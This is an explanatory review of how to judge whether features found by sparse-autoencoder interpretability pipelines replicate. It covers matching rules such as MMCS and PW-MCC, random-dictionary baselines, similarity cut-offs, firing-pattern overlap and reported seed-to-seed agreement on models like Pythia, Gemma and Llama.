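# What Counts as Replicating a Feature Found by Automated Interpretability

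## What does an automated interpretability pipeline discover, and what would repeating it mean?

Automated interpretability uses software to find patterns, called features, in a neural network's internal activity, describe them in words, and check the descriptions. Researchers used to do this work by hand. A single run can return thousands or even millions of features, and researchers use the resulting lists to study, steer and monitor language models. A second run of the same procedure often returns a different list. Whether the second list confirms the first depends on what changed between the runs and what researchers claimed based on the first.

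### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its activation, and each number is (loosely) the output of one neuron. Some neurons can be interpreted individually, but many respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a network may represent far more features than its activation vector has dimensions. Since there are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, the network can give each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, with every neuron contributing to many directions.

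Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and note that the standard extraction methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. This matters for replication because nobody has an independent list of a language model's true features to check a pipeline against, so agreement between runs is one of the few checks available.

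The standard extraction tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it has two halves:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes $z$, a list of $F$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its latent's value, to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The column belonging to a latent is its decoder vector, the direction which that latent adds when it is active, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

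$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, which only some variants use, penalizes activity and is weighted by $\alpha$. In their main experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues use a middle layer of the older language model GPT-2. There $F$ is 16,384, and at most 64 latents, or one in 256, are active on any token.

The variants differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse:

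- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of the remaining values to the loss, so every bit of activity costs something.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.

Counting active latents would be a more natural penalty than summing their values, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it. The L1 penalty, which uses the sum instead, also pushes down the values of latents that should be strongly active. TopK avoids this, as do Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn separately when a latent should switch on.

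Training yields directions that reconstruct activations sparsely, but the loss has no term for meaning, so it is an extra assumption that these directions line up with concepts. Many papers nevertheless call every latent a feature. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict a concept and to causally affect how the model expresses it. To judge replication, it is enough to define a feature as any pattern that a pipeline reports as represented in the activations (usually a direction with a description), and to treat a latent as the pipeline's candidate for a feature.

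### The pipeline, and where chance and choice come in

A researcher first picks a base model, a layer and a body of text, then runs the text through the model and stores the activation vectors from that layer. Which passages end up in the sample is partly luck.

Next, the researcher trains the dictionary, choosing the variant, the width $F$ and the level of sparsity. The result also depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training data, both of which are normally determined by a seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the latents may be dead, meaning that they never or almost never become active. Some researchers restart dead latents partway through training, using examples that the SAE reconstructs poorly, and this changes what the final dictionary contains. Many projects instead download a published dictionary, such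 as one from the Gemma Scope collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. This is sensible and saves computation, but everyone who uses the same dictionary shares the same seed, so agreement among their results is not evidence about what a different seed would produce.

The pipeline then needs text on which each latent is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through their models in stretches of 256 tokens. For a Gemma 2 dictionary with 131,000 latents, an average of 15 per cent of the latents in a layer were never active on this sample. That figure fell to 1 per cent when they switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data. It fell to 5 per cent when they kept the web text but used stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. The choice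 of sample text alone therefore determined whether about 18,000 latents per layer could be described at all.

A language model, the explainer, then reads some of the examples and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues showed theirs 40 examples of 32 tokens per latent, at an estimated cost of $200 per million latents. One latent was active on phrases about returning to something, circling back and being forced to retreat. The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. The description depends on which examples the explainer sees. When it saw only the most strongly activating ones, its descriptions were concise and specific but missed much of the latent's weaker activity. Random sampling from a wider range led to descriptions that covered more of that activity but sometimes captured the strongest examples less well,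 and sampling evenly from every tenth of the activation range could make them too broad to be informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead used up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range, and had the explainer always pick its most probable next token, which removes the randomness from text generation but not from example selection.

A newer approach, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), describes features without using examples. It inserts a decoder vector directly into a language model's activations and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe the inserted direction. The description no longer depends on which examples are selected, but it does depend on another training run, with its own data and presumably its own seed.

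The pipeline then scores the description by having a second language model, the scorer, use it to predict where the latent is active in text whose labels the scorer has not seen. The researcher chooses the scorer, the type of test and the counterexamples. Distinguishing a latent's examples from random text is much easier than distinguishing them from text that activates a latent with a similar decoder vector, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes both tests.

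Finally, somebody selects which descriptions to report, because 131,000 are too many to read. The selection may be based on score, the damage done by switching a latent off, relevance to a topic, or a random draw. Selection by score is fragile, although it looks like the most objective of these methods. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and redrew only the activating examples. For three of their four types of score, the ten best-scoring latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another only about as much as expected by chance. Two papers could therefore publish lists of top features from the same dictionary that have no features in common.

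### What can change between two runs

"We ran it again" can mean quite different things, and the runs test different things accordingly.

| What changes | What stays the same | What agreement would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Code, data, seed, software | The published numbers follow from the published procedure |
| Seed | Data, architecture, settings | The result does not hang on starting weights or data order |
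| Training text for the dictionary | Base model, architecture | The result does not hang on one corpus |
| Architecture or width | Base model, training text | The result does not hang on one way of enforcing sparsity, or on dictionary size |
| Explainer model | The dictionary | The description does not hang on which model wrote it |
| Base model | The general method | The pattern is not peculiar to one network |

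Even the top row is harder to achieve than it looks. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) points out that the same seed can put the random number generators of two software libraries into different internal states, and recommends saving the generator's complete state. A paper that gives its seed but not its software versions may therefore not give enough information to repeat the run exactly.

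Failures further down the table also mean different things. If a latent does not reappear when only the seed changes, the training procedure evidently did not determine it. If it does not reappear in a wider dictionary, the reason may be feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a broader one. A latent for "bank", for example, might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. It would be odd to count this as a plain failure. A new explainer can make the list read quite differently without changing any direction in the dictionary. A new base model poses a more basic problem because the two sets of decoder vectors are in different spaces, so researchers cannot compare them directly. They have to compare when the latents are active on shared text, or train one joint dictionary on both models.

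The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Generalizability means that results carry over to other contexts or populations. By these definitions, the top row of the table is reproduction. Repeating the work with new training text comes close to replication in the strict sense, and repeating it with a new base model is largely a test of generalizability.

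A run with a new seed on the old data fits neither of the first two definitions well. The conditions have changed, so it is not quite reproduction, but it also lacks the new data that replication requires. It seems best to treat it as a minimal form of replication. The National Academies expect near-bitwise agreement in many cases of reproduction, but they allow that replication may have no pass or fail answer and may be a matter of how closely one result matches another. Two dictionaries from different seeds never agree bit for bit, so one can only measure how closely they match. Papers on SAEs do not use the terms this way. Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare runs that differ only in the seed, ask whether features are "reproducible across training runs" and call what they measure "stability".

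Other bodies have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some fields treat the two as synonyms, while others fall into two groups with opposite definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions in 2020 to match other sciences, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) still takes replicability to mean a step-by-step copy with the original data and model, which the National Academies call reproducibility. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) further distinguishes direct replication, which changes the implementation, from conceptual replication, which redesigns the experiment. Because usage varies, a paper that states what it changed tells the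 reader more than one that says its features "replicate".

### What the claim is about

The right repetition also depends on the size of the claim. Somebody might claim, for example, that the particular direction of the latent for return and reversal exists in the model. Retraining the SAE once shows only whether the direction reappears in that run, so testing the claim takes many retrainings. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For each latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a close counterpart, which is the latent's reappearance probability.

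A claim about a whole dictionary, such as that other people can rely on it in their work, needs at least two complete runs and a comparison of everything in them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) propose that developers routinely report such a comparison, especially for dictionaries they intend to share. The result is an average over all latents, so it can be high even when the one latent somebody cares about is missing from one of the runs.

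Claims can also concern a region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found latents that almost never reappeared individually from seed to seed, although the subspaces they spanned together (all the directions one can build by combining them) stayed largely the same. Testing such a claim requires comparing the spans, because matching latents one by one would give the wrong answer.

Other claims are about methods, such as the claim that one SAE variant yields more interpretable features than another. Replicating these requires more seeds, but seeds alone are not enough because the description and scoring steps also vary. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of corpus, examples, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE architecture did, so a method claim must also hold when those choices change.

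We can compare two runs on four criteria at each of these levels. Count is whether the runs return the same number of features. Overlap is the share of features in one run that have a close counterpart in the other, under a stated matching rule. Explanation is whether the descriptions of matched features agree and predict activity equally well. Geometry is whether the directions themselves, or the subspaces they span, lie in the same part of activation space. Two runs can easily match on some criteria and not on others. Suppose a second run has no latent for return and reversal but has two narrower ones, for physical retreat and for going back to a topic. The count has gone up, the original latent may have no close counterpart, and neither new description matches the old one, yet the old direction may still lie almost exactly in the plane that the two new directions span.

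## How can one tell that two runs found the same feature?

To tell whether two runs found the same feature, researchers must first decide which latents to compare, and they can't match latents by number. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that if one shuffles the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and rearranges the columns of its decoder to match, the SAE computes exactly the same function but its latents are numbered differently. Training doesn't favor one order over another. In two of their SAEs that differ only in the seed, the latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often" is number 1,817 in one and number 66 in the other. Researchers therefore need a rule for pairing latents, and choosing that rule partly determines what "the same feature" means.

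### Matching by direction

Most rules compare decoder vectors by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, which is reasonable because doubling a decoder vector and halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

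The simplest rule is nearest-neighbour matching. For each latent in run A, one finds the most similar latent in run B. The average of these best similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Under this rule several latents in A can have the same counterpart in B. One-to-one matching forbids that. It gives every latent in A its own partner in B and chooses the partners so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all. Song and colleagues build their consistency score, PW-MCC, on it:

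$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, they average the score over all pairs of runs.

A small example shows how the rules can differ. Suppose each run has three latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
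| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for an average similarity of 0.72. Starting from B instead gives 0.68, so MMCS depends on which run comes first. A one-to-one matching can pair B1 with only one latent. If that is A1, A2's match has a similarity of only 0.20 and the total is 1.45. The best assignment pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2, for a total of 2.00 and an average of 0.67.

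So A1 is paired with a latent at 0.80 even though the other run has one at 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.7, both rules still count two of the three latents in A as shared. With a cut-off of 0.85, nearest-neighbour matching still counts two, but one-to-one matching counts only one. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity across the dictionary, sometimes by giving an individual latent a worse match. Nearest-neighbour matching therefore seems better for a claim about one particular feature. One-to-one matching has an advantage for a claim about a whole dictionary, because it prevents a handful of directions in B from serving as counterparts for hundreds of latents in A.

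On real dictionaries, the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching has mattered very little so far. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same cosine under both rules, and that the proportion of features counted as shared hardly changed. When Gerasimov and colleagues swapped one rule for the other, the intersection of the two sets of matched features was about 98 per cent of their union. The rules differ much more in computing time. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, and Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Nearest-neighbour matching needs little more than one large matrix multiplication. However, these checks all used pairs of runs with the same width and settings. If a wider dictionary has split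 one latent into two, both narrower latents may reasonably match the same parent, but one-to-one matching has to leave one of them out.

PW-MCC takes an absolute value, so it counts opposite directions as a perfect match. This is natural in general dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative. But in an SAE with non-negative activations, two opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions, so it would be strange to call them the same feature. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign.

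PW-MCC also averages over every latent, including those the dictionary didn't need. In one synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data built from 80 true features. The dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents can fit one true feature about equally well and different runs settle on different ones. The way the two scores are defined probably adds to the gap, since the comparison with the true features counts only the best 80 pairs and PW-MCC counts all 160. A low PW-MCC can therefore mean that the dictionary is too wide, even if each run has recovered the true features.

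Dead latents cause a similar problem. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which examines 40 released decoders, notes that dead latents still have directions, although they don't affect what the model computes. Any matching rule that uses only decoder weights will therefore include them. It seems sensible to remove dead latents before matching and to report how many there were.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that involves both halves of the SAE. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors $e$ and once on the decoder vectors $d$, and count latent $i$ as shared with latent $j$ only if

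$$\pi_{enc}(i) = \pi_{dec}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(e_i^A, e_j^B) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) \ge 0.7$$

A latent that fails this rule has no shared counterpart and is called an orphan. The rule requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree because the encoder vector helps determine when a latent is active and the decoder vector determines what it adds. The two matchings usually do agree. In Paulo and Belrose's main pair of SAEs, encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, and where the matchings disagreed, the cosine similarities were mostly low in both.

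*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an exception, an SAE in which more than half the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these latents had almost the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors. The same encoder direction formed again with other seeds, and attempts to interpret it failed. More than half the dictionary would have counted as replicated under nearest-neighbour matching on encoder vectors alone, because of this single direction.

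### What chance would score

An average similarity means little until one knows what unrelated dictionaries would score. This reference value is the null baseline. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model. But matching picks the best of $F$ candidates, and the best of many small numbers can be a good deal larger than a typical one. In high dimensions the cosines behave roughly like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the largest of $F$ standard normal draws is around $\sqrt{2\ln F}$. This gives

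$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \cos(a, b_j)\Big] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

For $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, the result is about 0.16. The approximation is slightly too high, and it is inaccurate when $d$ is very small.

The chance baseline depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of latents. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, an early post that used MMCS on 128-dimensional activations, found many latents whose best match had a cosine between 0.25 and 0.4, and noted that random directions would give about the same. In toy settings, random directions can score high enough to look like a successful match. In Song and colleagues' best-known synthetic comparison, which has 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, random directions would score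 about 0.6, so the standard SAEs may have recovered almost nothing.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the random baseline more exactly from the statistics of the largest among many random inner products. The predictions came within 0.03 per cent of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then compared SAEs trained on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113 against this baseline. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may therefore stop long before the directions have settled.

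On the larger Pythia-410M language model, Liu found that dictionaries of quite different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value, given enough training. These multiples aren't comparable with the 2.44 in the arithmetic model, because the baselines differ. The arithmetic model's baseline is about 0.30, so even two identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and the formula above gives a baseline of at most about 0.13 for the widest dictionaries in the study. There, 4.7 times random is a mean cosine of at most about 0.6, which is lower than the arithmetic model's 0.73. A paper should report both the raw score and the baseline, so that readers can make either comparison.

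A score above the baseline isn't enough either. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of SAEs without restarts. Liu attributes this to training dynamics. One plausible mechanism is that both runs reset their dead latents towards the same badly reconstructed examples, which would make the directions agree before either SAE had learned much from those examples.

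*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same kind of lag: with limited training on stored activations, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity of decoder vectors is within 1.5 per cent of its random baseline. The baseline there is specific to each metric, which matters because nearest-neighbour matching gets a higher score from random dictionaries than one-to-one matching does. (The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, and the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.)

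In a small study, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on 256-dimensional activations from a network that builds molecules step by step. They used five seeds and 32,054 molecules. Reconstruction error was only about 0.15 per cent of the variance, yet the average best match between seeds was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.71 per cent of the features had a match above 0.5, and 0.97 per cent, or about ten latents, had one above 0.7. No random pair reached either level, so this small core is probably real. A S and colleagues conclude that feature-level claims should be limited to that core, and that it makes no sense to cite a latent by number as if it existed outside its run. Given Liu's results, their 50 epochs of training may have been too few, and a longer run might have found a larger core.

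### Is a random dictionary too easy to beat?

The decoder vectors of two SAEs can have higher cosine similarities than random directions would, even if the SAEs share no individual feature. If a model's activations vary mostly within a smaller region of the $d$-dimensional space, two SAEs trained on them will tend to put their decoder vectors in that region, whereas a random dictionary spreads its directions evenly over all $d$ dimensions.

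The effective ranks that Gerasimov and colleagues computed for their decoder vectors are evidence that this happens. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions the vectors occupy. It was about 80 per cent of $d$ for features that almost always reappeared and 59 to 65 per cent for features that almost never did. Putting 60 per cent of 768 into the formula raises the baseline from 0.16 to about 0.21, and an uneven spread within those dimensions would raise it somewhat more.

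This matters a lot for averages only just above the baseline. In the drug-discovery study, the baseline would rise from 0.214 to the observed average of 0.237 if the decoder vectors effectively used 209 of the 256 dimensions, a milder concentration than Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features. That average is therefore weak evidence that anything beyond the core replicated. The ten latents that matched above 0.7 are unaffected, because matches that strong are still far beyond chance.

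A stricter null would use random vectors with the same covariance as the trained decoder vectors, so that they are concentrated in the same dimensions to the same degree. This would be the right comparison for a claim about individual features but the wrong one for a claim about the region as a whole, because the shared region would already be part of the chance baseline.

Some studies need a baseline for the opposite case, where everything that could replicate should. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* addresses studies in which researchers fine-tune a model, retrain the SAE at every checkpoint and track how the features move. Retraining alone moves features, so the control measures that drift by retraining the SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model. If the control gives a cosine of 0.8, then a cosine of 0.8 between checkpoints is not evidence that fine-tuning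 changed a feature.

### Where to put the cut-off

Calling a feature shared or orphan requires a cut-off, and most of these studies use 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues took this value from earlier work, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer it to other values.

The best argument for a threshold of 0.7 is that similarities often form two separate groups. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* describes peaks near 0.3 and 1, and Paulo and Belrose also found one group of close matches and one of poor ones. If few latents lie between the peaks, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 will give nearly the same count as 0.7. The two-peaked shape is also a good reason to report the whole distribution and not just the average. In the early post on small transformers, the number of closely matched latents increased as dictionaries grew. The number of unmatched ones increased faster, so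 MMCS fell, which looks like worsening replication.

When there is no clear second peak, the cut-off determines how many features count as replicated. In the drug-discovery study, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 nearly triples that number, from about 10 to about 28. One can't tell from the extra 18 or so latents themselves whether they are the same features.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a fairly loose match, equivalent to an angle of about 46 degrees. Only 49 per cent of each vector's squared length lies along the other. Matching at this level isn't transitive, since two latents can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other. With a cut-off of 0.9, any two latents that match the same third one have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. In 768 dimensions, 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random pairs, which rules out coincidence. But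 the two latents may still represent different, related features, such as a broad one and a narrower version of it.

Papers can address most of this with little extra work by reporting the shared fraction at several cut-offs. They should also report whether the ranking of methods or the main conclusion changes between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Matching by firing pattern

Two latents could add the same direction to the reconstruction and still be active on different text. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) argues that evaluations based on the cosine of decoder vectors conflate a claim about the decoder's geometry with a claim about the encoder's behaviour. For many purposes the claim about the encoder matters more, because explainers write their descriptions from the text on which a latent is active.

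The alternative is to run both SAEs on the same held-out text and compare where their latents are active. If $S_i$ is the set of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, the Jaccard overlap of two latents is

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses this measure because cosines would have been misleading. His SAEs allow each decoder vector only a few non-zero entries. The sparsest setting on Pythia-70M, where he compared firing patterns, was 7 non-zero entries out of 512. Such a vector can't have a cosine above about 0.12 with an ordinary decoder vector whose weight is spread evenly over all 512 entries, even if both latents are active on exactly the same tokens. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore have made replication impossible.

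Mendoza-Smith calls a latent novel if its best overlap with the reference dictionary is below 0.1 and shared if it is above 0.5. Between two ordinary SAEs that differed only in their seed, 68 per cent of the latents were novel. These SAEs were trained on 200,000 tokens from a very small model, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's main pair, so the figure may reflect short training more than firing patterns. It is mainly useful as a baseline for Mendoza-Smith's sparse decoders with 50 non-zero entries, which also had 68 per cent novel latents relative to an ordinary SAE. They therefore differed from an ordinary SAE no more than one with a new seed did.

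Firing overlap needs its own null baseline, which depends strongly on how often the latents are active. Mendoza-Smith drew random sets of tokens, each the same size as a latent's firing set. Between 97 and 100 per cent of these sets counted as novel, so rare latents fail to match by default. Very frequent latents can match by chance. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a third of all tokens will have an overlap of about 0.2, which is above the lower cut-off.

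Jaccard overlap is also low when one latent is much broader than the other. If one latent is active on 0.4 per cent of tokens and another is active on those tokens plus twice as many others, the overlap is 0.33, even though the second is active everywhere the first is. There doesn't seem to be a clean gap between matches and misses here either. When Mendoza-Smith compared a sparse-decoder SAE with 200 non-zero entries per vector to an ordinary one, 2,459 of the 4,096 latents had an overlap below 0.1, 57 were above 0.5, and about 1,580 fell in between.

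Matching by direction takes less compute, since it needs only the weights, and its null is easier to calculate. When the base models differ or the decoders have different constraints, features can be matched by firing pattern instead, but the result depends on the sample of text. For two seeds of the same SAE, it seems best to match by direction and then check the firing patterns of the matched pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training raised the agreement between decoders while the agreement between activations lagged behind. Anyone who compared only directions would have concluded too early that those features had replicated.

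### Counting over many runs

To estimate reappearance probabilities, Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and compare its latents with those of $N$ other runs. For latent $i$, with decoder vector $a_i$, and a cut-off $\theta$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big\}$$

The expression inside the sum is 1 when run $k$ contains a counterpart and 0 when it doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With their 95 comparison runs, a stable latent reappears in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most 4.

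The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents is the average share of features with a counterpart in another run. The individual values are more informative, because an average of 0.6 could come from a dictionary where 60 per cent of the latents always return and the rest never do, or from one where every latent has a 60 per cent chance of returning. A researcher could identify the dependable features and use only those in the first case, but not in the second.

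The number of runs limits how much one can say about a particular latent. If the runs are independent, the number in which the latent reappears follows a binomial distribution. A latent that appears in none of 8 other runs could still have a true reappearance probability as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 95 other runs, the limit drops to 3 per cent. So a latent that Paulo and Belrose report as found in only one of nine SAEs could still have a fair chance of appearing in the next one.

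Averages over pairs of runs need more care, because the pairs overlap. Nine runs form 36 pairs, and each run appears in eight of them, so one bad run lowers eight of the 36 scores. Treating the scores as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. In the worst case, where nearly all the variation comes from differences between runs and hardly any from particular pairings, the true standard error is almost three times the naive one. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore treats pairwise scores as dependent. A simple way to do this is to recompute the average with each run left out in turn and base the error bar on how much the average changes.

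Dependence is more serious when different SAEs start from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection did. An earlier study had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed. If two SAEs of the same shape start with identical weights, each latent is initially identical to the latent with the same index in the other SAE, and some of the similarity after training may be left over from the start. A random-dictionary null can't detect this, because it assumes independent starting points.

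Runs with different seeds may still share other training conditions. Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights but gave every SAE the same text in the same order. Their matches are therefore evidence that a feature reappears when the starting weights change, but they don't show whether it would reappear if the text were reshuffled.

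## How often do the same features come back, and what does it depend on?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, and only 42 per cent of the latents came back. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the feedforward block (MLP) in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. For a pair of SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Both figures come from their strict rule, which uses the encoder as well as the decoder, and are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026.

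An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both of them work, put the first figure at 53 per cent. The post and the paper use the same set-up and report the same average similarities, 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest. The difference probably comes from how the latents were counted, not from a new pair of SAEs, but the paper doesn't explain it. It seems safest to read the Pythia result as "around half".

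The EleutherAI post also uses a looser rule, which counts a latent as shared whenever its encoder and decoder matchings agree, whatever the cosine similarity. Under this rule, more than 30 per cent of the latents in a wide SAE, with 131,000 latents, still had no counterpart in the SAE trained with the other seed.

Paulo and Belrose then varied the settings on Pythia-160M. Overlap fell when they added latents or let more latents be active on each token, and rose with longer training. It was about the same across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (both standard ReLU and Gated) overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even after they controlled for sparsity. Earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2, but those used smaller ReLU dictionaries. The drop from 42 per cent on Pythia to 30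 per cent on Llama fits the effect of width, but it can't be attributed to width alone because the base model and the training text also changed.

They attribute the differences between seeds to the SAE loss being nonconvex. It has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches. TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous, meaning a tiny change in the input can swap one active latent for another. They also considered feature absorption, where a specific latent (say, for the word "lion") takes over cases that a general one (for words starting with L) should cover. Different seeds could absorb different cases and so learn different latents. But absorption increases with longer training, and longer training made their SAEs agree more, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

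### Agreement in seven kinds of SAE

Song and colleagues report much higher agreement. They trained seven kinds of SAE with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens. The model was again Pythia-160M, but the SAEs were trained at layer 8 and on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the mean PW-MCC between seeds, using three seeds for Pythia and two for Gemma.

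| SAE variant | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries of increasing size) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal (L1 penalty that shifts towards counting active latents) | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK ranks first on both models, but the rest of the ranking differs between them. JumpReLU is second to last on Pythia and second on Gemma.

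These figures are also best cases, because Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each variant and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, five of the seven variants did best at the sparsest setting tested, which for TopK was 20 active latents per token, so even sparser settings may score higher. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap rises as fewer latents are active.

Agreement also depends strongly on how often a feature is active. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the 127 rarest features, active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches in the other run. The largest group, about 10,000 features active between 54 and 1,200 times per million, averaged 0.84, and the 33 most frequent features averaged 0.96. One likely reason is that the rarest features have fewer training examples. Each would be active only about 50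 to 1,200 times over 500 million training tokens.

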